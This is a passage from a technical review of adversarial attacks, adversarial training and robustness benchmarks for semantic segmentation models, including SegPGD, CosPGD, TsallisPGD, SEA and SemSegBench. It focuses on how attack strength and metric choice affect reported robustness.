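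$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \lVert\nabla_u L_{CE}\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)+(1-p_y)^2.$$

Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls towards zero, so the pixels that the model already gets confidently wrong influence the attack most. In segmentation, this can keep the attack from flipping the pixels that are still correct. Classification doesn't have this problem because the attack succeeds once the single label flips. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss during attacks and found that misclassified pixels made up most of it.

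### How the newer attacks weight pixels

The attacks that followed keep PGD's basic procedure but multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a weight $w$. In the table, $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps, and a pixel counts as correct if the model currently gives it the right label.

| Attack | Weight $w$ of a pixel |
|---|---|
| PGD | $1$ |
| SegPGD | $1-\lambda(t)$ if correct, $\lambda(t)$ if wrong, with $\lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$ |
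| CosPGD | $p_y/\lVert p\rVert_2$ |
| Masked cross-entropy | $1$ if correct, $0$ if wrong |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}\,p_y\ln(1+1/p_y)$ |
| TsallisPGD | $p_y^{\,1-q}$, with $q$ rising from $-2$ to $1$ |

SegPGD starts with only the correctly classified pixels and ends by treating all pixels almost equally. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities $p$ and a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The formula in the table treats this similarity as a fixed factor within each step. Croce and colleagues introduced the masked and Jensen-Shannon attacks. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probability distribution is from the true label's. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times the weight shown in the table.

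TsallisPGD, the 2026 attack by Matyasko and colleagues, replaces cross-entropy with

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

which becomes ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1. Going by the lower bound on the gradient, the pixels with the most influence are those with $p_y=(1-q)/(2-q)$. At $q=-2$ that is 0.75, so the attack begins with pixels that are correct and fairly confident. As $q$ rises, the peak moves down to zero.

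Suppose a model with two classes, road and person, assigns a road probability of 0.9 to road pixel A and 0.01 to road pixel B, so it is confidently right about A and confidently wrong about B. With two classes, the gradient length is exactly $\sqrt{2}(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This gives 0.14 for A and 1.40 for B. Multiplying each length by the pixel's weight gives that pixel's influence on the attack.

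| Attack | Weight of A | Weight of B | Pull of B divided by pull of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1 | 9.9 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD, last of 300 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.8 |
| CosPGD | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.34 | 0.023 | 0.68 |
| TsallisPGD, first step | 0.73 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
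| TsallisPGD, halfway | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| TsallisPGD, last step | 1 | 1 | 9.9 |

Only the ratio matters, because the attack uses just the sign of the sum. Under PGD, the pixel that is already misclassified outweighs nine pixels like A. All the newer attacks reduce the misclassified pixel's influence, at least at the start.

Gu and colleagues found that misclassified pixels can become correct again once an attack ignores them, so SegPGD gradually brings them back. How much this matters seems to depend on the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues found that masking out misclassified pixels was strongest mainly at large budgets, and the Jensen-Shannon loss at small ones. They suggest that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, while a small one leaves them close to it.

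### Which attack is strongest

Published comparisons disagree about whether CosPGD or SegPGD is the stronger attack. Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD much stronger, which they attribute to SegPGD's abrupt switch between correct and wrong pixels. They also measured fewer changes of gradient direction with CosPGD. Croce and colleagues found SegPGD stronger. On one of their robust models at 8/255, SegPGD reduced mIoU to 41.4, compared with 47.3 for CosPGD.

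The two groups may have tested different versions of CosPGD. The CosPGD paper turns the class scores into probabilities with softmax, so raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Croce and colleagues, who wrote their own version without the original group's code, describe passing each score separately through a sigmoid. If a misclassified pixel has a score of 2 for its true class and 7 for another, softmax gives it a weight of 0.007 and the sigmoid version gives it 0.66, so the sigmoid version loses most of the intended reduction in that pixel's weight.

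Croce and colleagues also ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, but ran their own losses with APGD, the PGD variant from AutoAttack that adjusts its step size during the attack. Their comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser.

Matyasko and colleagues removed this difference. They ran every loss with APGD, using 300 iterations and one random start, on seven models from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, with three budgets per model, for a total of 21 settings. They chose the schedule for $q$ from six candidates on separate validation images and kept it fixed. TsallisPGD had the best average rank for mIoU of the six attacks (1.57), ahead of CosPGD (2.57) and SegPGD (3.52). It gave the lowest mIoU, or tied for the lowest, in 13 of the 21 settings.

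The table shows one robust model's mIoU under each attack. The model combines the segmentation head UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt, and scores 75.2 on clean VOC images. The last row, from Croce and colleagues, is for an ensemble of attacks.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.5 | 45.8 | 23.2 |
| SegPGD | 64.7 | 39.1 | 11.6 |
| CosPGD | 65.0 | 40.1 | 12.6 |
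| Jensen-Shannon | 64.8 | 41.5 | 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 65.8 | 40.4 | 10.1 |
| TsallisPGD | 64.7 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
| SEA (ensemble) | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |

Replacing plain cross-entropy with a newer loss makes a large difference at the larger budgets, but the choice among the newer losses matters much less. At 8/255, TsallisPGD beats SegPGD by only 0.1 points, and on a Cityscapes model trained with an older defence, CosPGD slightly beats TsallisPGD at all three budgets. The ensemble beats each individual attack by more than four points at 8/255 and 12/255. The ensemble comparison uses results from two papers, but the masked attack appears in both and its results differ by at most 0.2 points, so the set-ups are close enough to compare.

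### SEA, an ensemble of attacks

The ensemble is the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, or SEA, which Croce and colleagues built as a counterpart to AutoAttack. It runs three attacks of 300 steps each, using masked cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon, and a version of masked cross-entropy aimed at mIoU. The version for mIoU rests on a simple inequality. For a class with $N$ true pixels,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\le\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{TP}{N},$$

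so lowering the share of correctly labelled pixels in each class forces mIoU down too. The attack divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. If road has nine times as many pixels as person, each person pixel counts nine times as much.

Each of the three attacks also runs 90 steps at twice its final perturbation budget, 90 at one and a half times the final budget, and 120 at the final budget. It shrinks the perturbation to fit whenever the budget drops. Croce and colleagues had noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the final budget, and this schedule worked better than either more steps or more random starts.

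SEA then keeps the worst result for each image, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. Different attacks succeed on different images, so the combined score can be well below the score under any single attack. At 8/255, the strongest of the three attacks reduced the UPerNet model in the table to 38.4 mIoU, and the ensemble reduced it to 34.6.

To find the worst-case pixel accuracy, one can take the most damaging attack on each image separately. Finding the worst-case mIoU is harder because the score pools pixels across the whole test set, so the best attack to choose for one image depends on the attacks chosen for the others. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU, until no switch helps.

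SEA's results are stable, with mIoU varying by about 0.1 points across three random seeds at 8/255. Raising the steps from 300 to 500 lowered mIoU by about as much. But all three attacks need usable gradients, so SEA could still overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a gradient-free attack to future work.

### How SAT, DDC-AT and PIR-AT work

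Standard adversarial training (SAT), which other papers call PGD-AT, is the simplest of the three defences. Each training batch is half clean images and half images attacked with three steps of PGD. Xu, Zhao and Jia used SAT in 2021 as the baseline for their own method, dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT). DDC-AT keeps the half-and-half split but adds branches to the network during training and assigns pixels to them according to how they behave near decision boundaries. Gu and colleagues later introduced SegPGD-AT, which also keeps the split but creates the attacked images with three or seven steps of SegPGD.

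Croce and colleagues introduced PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training), which takes its backbone from an ImageNet classifier that has already gone through adversarial training, instead of the usual one trained on clean images. The head starts from random weights. The whole network is then trained only on attacked images, usually made with five steps of PGD at 4/255.

### One model, two very different scores

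A short attack can make a model look much more robust than it is, as the results for DDC-AT show. A PSPNet trained with DDC-AT has a published mIoU of 23.0 under ten steps of CosPGD at 8/255. Matyasko and colleagues report an mIoU of 1.5 for such a model under 300 steps of CosPGD at 1/255, even though the perturbation limit was an eighth as large.

Before attributing the gap between the two figures to the number of steps, we have to rule out other explanations. A difference in dataset would matter little here, because Matyasko and colleagues got 1.5 on both VOC and Cityscapes. The 23.0 most likely refers to VOC, where Agnihotri and colleagues tested this model.

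The groups all seem to have tested the same weights. Gu and colleagues and Halmosi and colleagues both used weights released by the DDC-AT team. Croce and colleagues and Matyasko and colleagues probably did too, since their clean VOC scores of 76.0 and 76.9 are close to the 75.9 reported by Gu and colleagues. Halmosi and colleagues measured only 67.5, but they left out the overlapping crops and mirrored copies that raise the published score. When they put these back, they could reproduce that score.

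A budget of 1 covers the full pixel range on a 0–1 scale but only 1/255 of it on a 0–255 scale. All four of these groups use the 0–1 scale, so budgets of 8/255 and 1/255 are fractions of the full pixel range.

What remains is the strength of the attack. The table lists tests of the DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC.

| Tested by | Attack | Budget | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 28.5 |
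| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 10.5 |
| Croce and colleagues | CosPGD, 300 steps | 8/255 | 3.2 |
| Croce and colleagues | SEA | 8/255 | 0.0 |
| Halmosi and colleagues | Worst of ten attacks | 8/255 | 0.0 |
| Croce and colleagues | SEA | 2/255 | 0.1 |
| Matyasko and colleagues | CosPGD with APGD, 300 steps | 1/255 | 1.5 |
| Matyasko and colleagues | TsallisPGD, 300 steps | 1/255 | 1.1 |

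Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The worst-case score at 8/255 therefore can't be higher than 1.1, and the 23.0 found by the short attack is too high by more than 20 points. Ten steps were enough to use up the budget, since a pixel value can reach its edge in four steps with the step size of 0.01 that Gu and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues normally use. The attack needs the extra steps to find the right combination of changes.

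Short attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. In tests by Gu and colleagues on VOC, DDC-AT beat SAT by 28.5 to 20.0 under ten steps of PGD, but SAT led by 13.9 to 10.5 under 100 steps. A benchmark table of 10-step or 20-step scores may therefore rank defended models by how much they slow an attack. Running a long attack at a small budget is an easy check. If the model scores lower than the table reports for a larger budget, the table's score is too high.

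### What made the difference in training

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 defended models and traced the failures mainly to the clean half of the training batches. They retrained SAT and SegPGD-AT on attacked images only and ran their ten attacks on everything. These are the results for PSPNet on Cityscapes at 8/255:

| Training | Attacked share of each batch | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
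| DDC-AT | 50% | 63.9 | 0.01 |
| SAT | 50% | 61.9 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD-AT | 50% | 59.7 | 0.01 |
| SAT | 100% | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| SegPGD-AT | 100% | 31.2 | 20.3 |

Training only on attacked images gave some real robustness but halved the score on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues say they first became suspicious because the models trained on batches that were half clean images had kept their clean scores, whereas robust classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues hadn't released their models, so the SegPGD-AT results come from retrained versions.

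Removing the clean images from training doesn't always make a model robust, though. Croce and colleagues started from an ordinary backbone and trained the UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T only on attacked VOC images, using two attack steps and 50 epochs (passes through the training data). It scored 77.4 on clean images and 0.1 under attack at 4/255. The same training from a robust backbone gave 75.9 and 60.8. With five attack steps, training from the ordinary backbone also worked, but less well.

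The next table gives the main PIR-AT results in mIoU, all under SEA. "AT" means the same training started from an ordinary backbone. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and Segmenter is a segmentation model built around it. An appendix table in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* seems to have two columns swapped for PIR-AT, so the original paper is the safer source.

| Dataset and model | Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
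|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PIR-AT | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| VOC, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | AT | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| VOC, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | PIR-AT | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| VOC, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | PIR-AT | 76.6 | 66.0 | 36.4 | 6.2 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | AT | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | PIR-AT | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
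| ADE20K, Segmenter, ViT-S | AT | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, ViT-S | PIR-AT | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

With five attack steps and equally long training, as in this table, the robust backbone gave better scores on both clean and attacked images. On VOC, however, it mostly saved training time. The UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, starting from an ordinary backbone, reached 35.1 at 8/255 after 300 epochs, about the same as PIR-AT after 50. This sixfold saving doesn't include the time needed to train the robust classifier, which Croce and colleagues could download.

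The robustness of PIR-AT models doesn't look like gradient masking. If misleading gradients were the main protection, perturbations computed on other models should have worked comparatively well. At 8/255, perturbations that Croce and colleagues computed on an ordinary Segmenter lowered the PIR-AT version's mIoU only from 28.7 to 28.0. Perturbations from the AT version lowered it to 23.8, and SEA, computed directly on the PIR-AT model, lowered it to 5.4. Still, 5 mIoU on ADE20K is very low, even if it's far higher than DDC-AT's result on the easier VOC.

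### Small objects disappear first

Halmosi and colleagues confirmed the VOC result with their own set of ten attacks, which includes an earlier version of SEA with four losses. At 8/255, they measured 32.8 mIoU for the ConvNeXt-T model trained with PIR-AT, which they call SEA-AT. This is close to the 34.6 under SEA. They also computed mIoU for each image separately and averaged the results. On clean images, the scores were similar, at 72.1 pooled and 74.1 averaged over images, but under attack the average over images was only 13.2.

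The gap comes mostly from small objects. When a class's pixels are pooled over the whole test set, one large bird that the model still segments under attack can make up for many small birds that it misses. Averaging the score over images gives each image with a missed small bird as much weight as the image with the large one. In the predicted label maps, the small birds disappear completely and a large one stays mostly intact. The background also raises the pooled score, since it covers 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set.

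So a model whose pooled mIoU falls to 33 under attack, a bit less than half its earlier score, loses the object entirely on many images. The pooled score therefore doesn't show how well the model labels a typical image. The average over images is probably more relevant for a car that has to notice a distant pedestrian, but hardly anyone reports it.

### EroSeg-AT and the return of short tests

Newer defences still tend to rely on short attacks. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose EroSeg-AT, which trains on a new attack called EroSeg. CosPGD and TsallisPGD give confident correct pixels the most weight early on. EroSeg begins with correct pixels about which the model is unsure and spreads from there. At step $t$ it includes correct pixels with a confidence below

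$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},$$

with $\tau_0$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.8. The threshold is 0.91 at the first step and 0.98 at the third, so within a few steps the attack covers nearly every correct pixel. EroSeg also gives objects more weight than background, 0.7 against 0.3. The idea is that changing the labels of vulnerable pixels weakens the context that supports their more stable neighbours.

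Song and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with five different attacks and compared the results at 8/255. These are some of their mIoU scores for DeepLabv3 on VOC, with seven attack steps in training:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| SegPGD | 67.9 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| CosPGD | 66.1 | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| EroSeg | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

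EroSeg-AT is slightly ahead under attack and clearly ahead on clean images. But every model lost about a third of its score when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, so the scores were still falling fast when the test stopped. The paper sets a parameter $\alpha$, presumably the step size, to 0.001. If the PGD tests used the same value, 10 steps could move a pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the budget, and 20 steps by at most 0.02, still less than the full budget.

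EroSeg-AT's training objective combines clean and attacked images, as in the models whose scores Halmosi and colleagues reduced to zero. EroSeg-AT may be more robust than those models, but a test with 20 steps of PGD can't show it, whereas a test with SEA or 300 steps of any of the reweighted attacks could.

It is also unclear whether training with a stronger attack helps. Gu and colleagues reported clear gains from training with SegPGD instead of PGD, but Song and colleagues found that SegPGD training did slightly worse than PGD training on DeepLabv3. Croce and colleagues tried their own attack losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this for the Jensen-Shannon loss, because ignoring confidently wrong pixels helps an attacker but does little in training to correct the network's worst mistakes.

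## SemSegBench: segmentation models under attack and corruption

Most published segmentation models have had no training against attacks. SemSegBench, the segmentation half of the Mannheim group's 2025 benchmark pair, compares 76 of them under attack and corruption, with 2,052 evaluations. The group wanted to know whether models that do well on clean images are also more robust, and whether the type and size of the backbone affect robustness. The corruption tests are more useful for answering these questions than the main attack test, which reduced nearly every model's score to close to zero.

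### Which models the benchmark compares

Each of the 76 models combines a backbone, a head and a training dataset, so a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone counts three times, once each for ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC 2012. The table sorts the models by backbone. Its last three columns count the pairs (one backbone with one head) available for each dataset.

| Backbone | Type | Heads | Pairs | ADE20K | Cityscapes | VOC |
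|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50, 101 | Convolutional | DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+, PSPNet, Mask2Former (not with ResNet-18) | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| UNet | Convolutional | Its own | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| InternImage, six sizes | Deformable convolutions | UPerNet | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Swin, three sizes | Transformer | Mask2Former | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MiT-B0 to B5 | Transformer | SegFormer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
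| BEiT, two sizes | Transformer | UPerNet | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 29 | 25 | 26 | 20 |

UNet is an early network from medical imaging, and DeepLabV3 is the predecessor of DeepLabV3+. BEiT is a vision transformer pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Mask2Former, from 2022, predicts a set of masks, each with one class, instead of classifying the pixels one by one. The newest backbone is InternImage, from 2023.

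The table contains 29 different pairs and 71 trained models. The other five of the 76 are probably Cityscapes models that appear twice, because the group tested some of these at two image sizes, 512 × 512 and 512 × 1024. The sample is much less varied than one would expect from the number 76, and many of the 29 pairs are different sizes of the same design.

Most heads also appear with only one type of backbone. SegFormer uses only MiT, while DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+ and PSPNet use only ResNet. If SegFormer beats PSPNet, the cause could be the backbone, the head or the training. Only two heads allow a fairer comparison of backbone types. Mask2Former is paired with ResNet and Swin, and UPerNet is paired with BEiT and InternImage on ADE20K.

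### How the group tested them

SemSegBench attacked each model with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, using 20 steps for each attack. It ran each attack under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with a step size of 0.01, and again under an ℓ2 budget that the paper prints as 64, with a step size of 0.1. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

The group applied the 15 standard corruption types to the validation images at severity 3. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, a companion paper with the same list of models, explains that they chose this level because Michaelis and colleagues had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The group also ran the Cityscapes models on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

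None of the 76 models had adversarial training. An appendix discusses defended models, but its numbers come from earlier papers.

### ReM and GAM

Two measures summarise the results. The Reliability Measure (ReM) is a model's lowest score across the attacks, and the Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) is its lowest score across the corruptions at one severity $s$:

$$\mathrm{ReM}=\min_{a}\,\mathrm{mIoU}_a,\qquad \mathrm{GAM}_s=\min_{c}\,\mathrm{mIoU}_{c,s},$$

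where $a$ runs over PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and $c$ over the 15 corruptions. The group calculates ReM separately for ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

Taking the minimum makes sense for attacks because each attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case score. The bound would be even tighter if ReM chose an attack for each image, as SEA does, instead of one for the whole test set.

For corruptions the case is weaker. Nobody chooses the weather to hit a model where it is weakest, and someone who runs a model all year may care more about its average score. The two summaries can rank models differently, as five of the Cityscapes results from Kamann and Rother show:

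| Model | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Fog | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCNN | 58.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 | 31.2 | 5.5 |
| PSPNet | 53.2 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 8.4 | 34.4 | 25.7 | 8.4 |

GSCNN has the better mean, largely because of fog, but PSPNet has the better minimum. GSCNN's minimum comes from noise and PSPNet's from snow, so two models with the same GAM can have quite different weaknesses.

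*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* reports a very high correlation between GAM and the mean score at severity 3 among the Cityscapes models, and concludes that the two are interchangeable. That seems reasonable for broad comparisons, such as between a weak family of models and a strong one. But the two metrics could still rank models with similar scores in a different order, as they do with GSCNN and PSPNet.

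GAM also depends on which corruptions are included, since adding one can lower a model's GAM but never raise it. A GAM over 15 corruptions therefore isn't comparable with one over 23, the number in the group's detection benchmark. If one corruption at severity 3 is much harsher than the rest, GAM is the score under that corruption. Likewise, adding an attack can lower ReM but not raise it, which matters for Mask2Former.

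### Nearly every model fails under the ℓ∞ attack

At 8/255, CosPGD brought almost every model to an mIoU of about 0.0 on all three datasets. The benchmark shows its attack results mainly as scatter plots, but the earlier CosPGD paper by Agnihotri and colleagues gives exact scores for one of the same designs, SegFormer with the smallest MiT backbone, on ADE20K. These are its mIoU scores after 20 steps:

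| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.21 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| SegPGD | 2.91 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| CosPGD | 1.87 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ten steps of CosPGD at 8/255 were enough to reduce the score to 0.00. Older convolutional models do no better. DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 scores 76.2 on clean VOC images, but 100 steps of CosPGD at 8/255 reduced its score almost to zero. PGD reduced it to 6.8 and SegPGD to 2.7.

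The models' failure under ℓ∞ attacks is a solid result, but their scores are too close together to compare them. SemSegBench found no relation between ReM under ℓ∞ attacks and the other measures, and it acknowledges that attacks of this size are "simply too strong to analyze correlations". The difference between scores of 0.00 and 0.02, for example, is too small to interpret. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that better models are equally fragile, or that size and backbone make no difference.

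PGD and SegPGD leave some models with a few points of mIoU. Where CosPGD reduces a model's mIoU to zero, those points only reflect how inefficiently PGD attacks that model and are not a ranking of robustness. The group finds that scores under different attacks mostly correlate well, except for CosPGD under ℓ∞.

A meaningful comparison of ordinary models would need a much smaller attack budget than the usual 8/255, probably 1/255 or less. Even at 2/255, the SegFormer in the table keeps less than 2 points under CosPGD.

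### Mask2Former only looks robust

In the main results, Mask2Former appears more robust than other models, including InternImage, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. But its ReM was calculated using only PGD, the weakest of the three attacks. The other two, SegPGD and CosPGD, reweight the loss of each pixel, and the group could not extract per-pixel losses from Mask2Former's implementation. For the SegFormer in the table above, using only PGD would have raised ReM from 0.00 to 0.46 at 8/255 and from 1.87 to 4.21 at 2/255.

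The difficulty comes from Mask2Former's design. Training pairs each predicted mask with a true region and compares the two as wholes. At test time, though, the model computes a score for each class at each pixel by multiplying each mask's class probability by the degree to which the pixel belongs to that mask, then adding up the products. Suppose one mask is road with probability 0.9 and includes the pixel to a degree of 0.8, and another is person with probability 0.7 and includes it to a degree of 0.3. Counting only these classes, the pixel scores 0.72 for road and 0.21 for person. An attacker could compute a loss from these scores and weight it by pixel as usual. The group considered the necessary code changes beyond the benchmark's scope.

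It ran a second test using PGD with a smaller budget of 2/255 but 40 steps instead of 20. The order reversed on ADE20K, where Mask2Former fell to 0.35 mIoU while a SegFormer kept 3.8.

This result also settles the question for the larger budget, because this Mask2Former's worst-case score at 8/255 can't be higher than the 0.35 measured at 2/255. The group concludes that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack", but then suggests that the masking in its attention layers makes its features sparse, which would make the model somewhat more robust by nature. The second explanation fits the retest poorly, because if the masking gave real protection, Mask2Former should have held up at least as well as SegFormer under the longer attack.

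The paper does not name the backbone of the Mask2Former it attacked in the retest, so the result may not apply equally to all five versions. It also labels the SegFormer as MiT-B1, but this is probably wrong, because the scores of 3.8 mIoU and 6.73 mean class accuracy are exactly those that Agnihotri and colleagues had published for MiT-B0 under the same attack. SegFormer is well ahead with either backbone.

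Nobody repeated the ℓ2 test in this way. Mask2Former's apparent advantage there also depends on PGD alone, and deserves the same doubt.

### How large an ℓ2 budget of 64 is

Many models keep part of their score under the ℓ2 attack. The paper describes segmentation models as slightly more robust to ℓ2 attacks than to ℓ∞ attacks. Whether this is fair depends on what the budget of 64 means, since the paper gives no unit.

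Suppose first that 64 refers to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A 512 × 512 colour image has 3 × 512 × 512 = 786,432 colour values. The largest perturbation that the ℓ∞ attack may make changes every one of them by 8/255, and its ℓ2 length is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{786{,}432}\approx 27.8.$$

An ℓ2 budget of 64 on this scale would allow every perturbation the ℓ∞ attack can make, and far larger ones. A model's worst-case score under ℓ2 could then be no higher than under ℓ∞, where it is about zero for nearly all models. ℓ2 scores well above zero would only mean that the ℓ2 attack had missed perturbations that the ℓ∞ attack finds easily.

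The real budget is almost certainly 64/255, or about 0.25. For its ℓ2 setting, the benchmark cites the CosPGD paper, which uses budgets of 64/255 and 128/255 with steps of 0.1 and 0.2. The benchmark also shortens 8/255 to 8 elsewhere. If each ℓ2 step has a length of 0.1, as is usual, 20 steps could cover a distance of at most 2, so a budget of 64 would never limit the attack.

(Two figure captions, for ADE20K and VOC, give the ℓ2 budget as 8/255. That is probably a slip carried over from the description of the ℓ∞ attack. If it were correct, the perturbations would be eight times smaller again.)

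A budget of 0.25 is less than 1% of the 27.8 that the ℓ∞ attack can use. On the 0–255 scale, the attacker could change 64 of the 786,432 colour values by 8 steps each, or 4,096 of them by one step each. If the attacker spread this budget evenly over all the values, an 8-bit image file couldn't store the perturbation, because saving rounds away any change smaller than half a step.

The budget is so small because it comes from work on classifiers, which often uses tiny images. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, 64/255 allows an average change of 1.2 steps per value, 16 times as much as on a 512 × 512 image. Larger images spread the same budget over more pixels, so a Cityscapes model tested at 512 × 1024 faces a slightly milder attack per pixel than one tested at 512 × 512.

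The benchmark gives no reason to think that segmentation models resist ℓ2 attacks better than ℓ∞ attacks. Even the tiny ℓ2 perturbations it uses reduce the models' performance considerably. But because the perturbations are so small, scores do not all fall to zero, and this is the benchmark's only attack test that can distinguish between models. SegFormer and InternImage kept some of their performance when they had large backbones.

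The exact ℓ2 scores may still be too high. Agnihotri and colleagues found that under ℓ2, too, CosPGD's lead over PGD and SegPGD grew considerably with the number of steps, which suggests that CosPGD was still finding better perturbations. Twenty steps may therefore be too few here, even if they are enough when the score is already zero.

### Clean scores and robustness

The benchmark's summary reports a strong positive correlation for segmentation models between clean performance, robustness to ℓ2 attacks, and GAM. Its appendix also finds a strong correlation between clean and ℓ2 scores, but only "some correlation" between clean scores and GAM, and no high correlation between ℓ2 scores and GAM. The appendix's account seems more careful because it treats each pair of measures separately. If this account is right, then, as the group itself concludes, resisting tiny attacks and resisting corruption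 are partly separate abilities, and a method that improves one may not help with the other.

The correlation between clean scores and scores under attack or corruption is partly automatic, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. If three models score 40, 45 and 50 on clean images and a corruption removes 60% of each score, they end up at 16, 18 and 20. The correlation is perfect, yet no model resists the corruption better than another in relative terms. A relative measure such as rPC is needed to find out whether models with higher clean scores also keep a larger share of their score.

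The correlation is still useful for choosing a model. InternImage was among the best models on both clean and corrupted images, while DeepLabV3 performed poorly on corrupted ones. InternImage also lost a significant part of its score under corruption, so ranking best in the benchmark only means that a model was less affected than the others.

To check whether these patterns depend on using mIoU, the group also recorded pixel accuracy and mean class accuracy, which is the share of correctly labelled pixels in each class, averaged over classes. All three measures correlated highly on clean, attacked and corrupted images from all three datasets, which is reassuring about the ranking of models. But all three pool the pixels of the whole test set, so they share the weakness that Halmosi and colleagues found in pooled mIoU, where a few large objects can hide the loss of many small ones.

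### Transformers, convolutions and InternImage

SemSegBench concludes that segmentation models with transformer backbones are more robust to image corruptions than those with convolutional backbones. This result depends heavily on which models are chosen to represent each type.

InternImage, the best model under corruption, is grouped with the transformers in the comparison, although it uses deformable convolutions and no attention. There is some case for this grouping, because InternImage copies the general layout of a transformer and its convolutions adapt to the image content, somewhat as attention does. But it is still a convolutional network in the ordinary sense, and its developers presented it as one, naming deformable convolutions as its basis in the title of the paper that introduced it.

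The group's labels count InternImage as a transformer, so 17 of the 29 pairs have transformer backbones and 12 have convolutional ones. If InternImage is counted as convolutional instead, the numbers are 11 and 18, and the best model under corruption is then convolutional.

Without InternImage, the convolutional side has eleven ResNet pairs and one UNet. Both designs date from 2015, while all the transformers are from 2021 or later. The segmentation benchmark doesn't include ConvNeXt, the obvious modern convolutional counterpart to Swin. Comparing old and new backbones would therefore look almost the same as the group's comparison of convolutions and transformers.

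Other work suggests that the age of the models explains much of the difference. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared models ranging from ResNets to recent transformers and found that the recent models, including the transformers and ConvNeXt, were far more robust than the ResNet baselines. However, the newer models' uncertainty estimates were not better overall.

An independent comparison supports the group's results for one pair of models. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), ordinarily trained SegFormers resisted corruption better than DeepLabV3+ models. This makes SegFormer's advantage over the older design more credible, but it doesn't show whether attention is the reason, because the two models differ in head, backbone and age. Later work on training and design addresses that question more directly.

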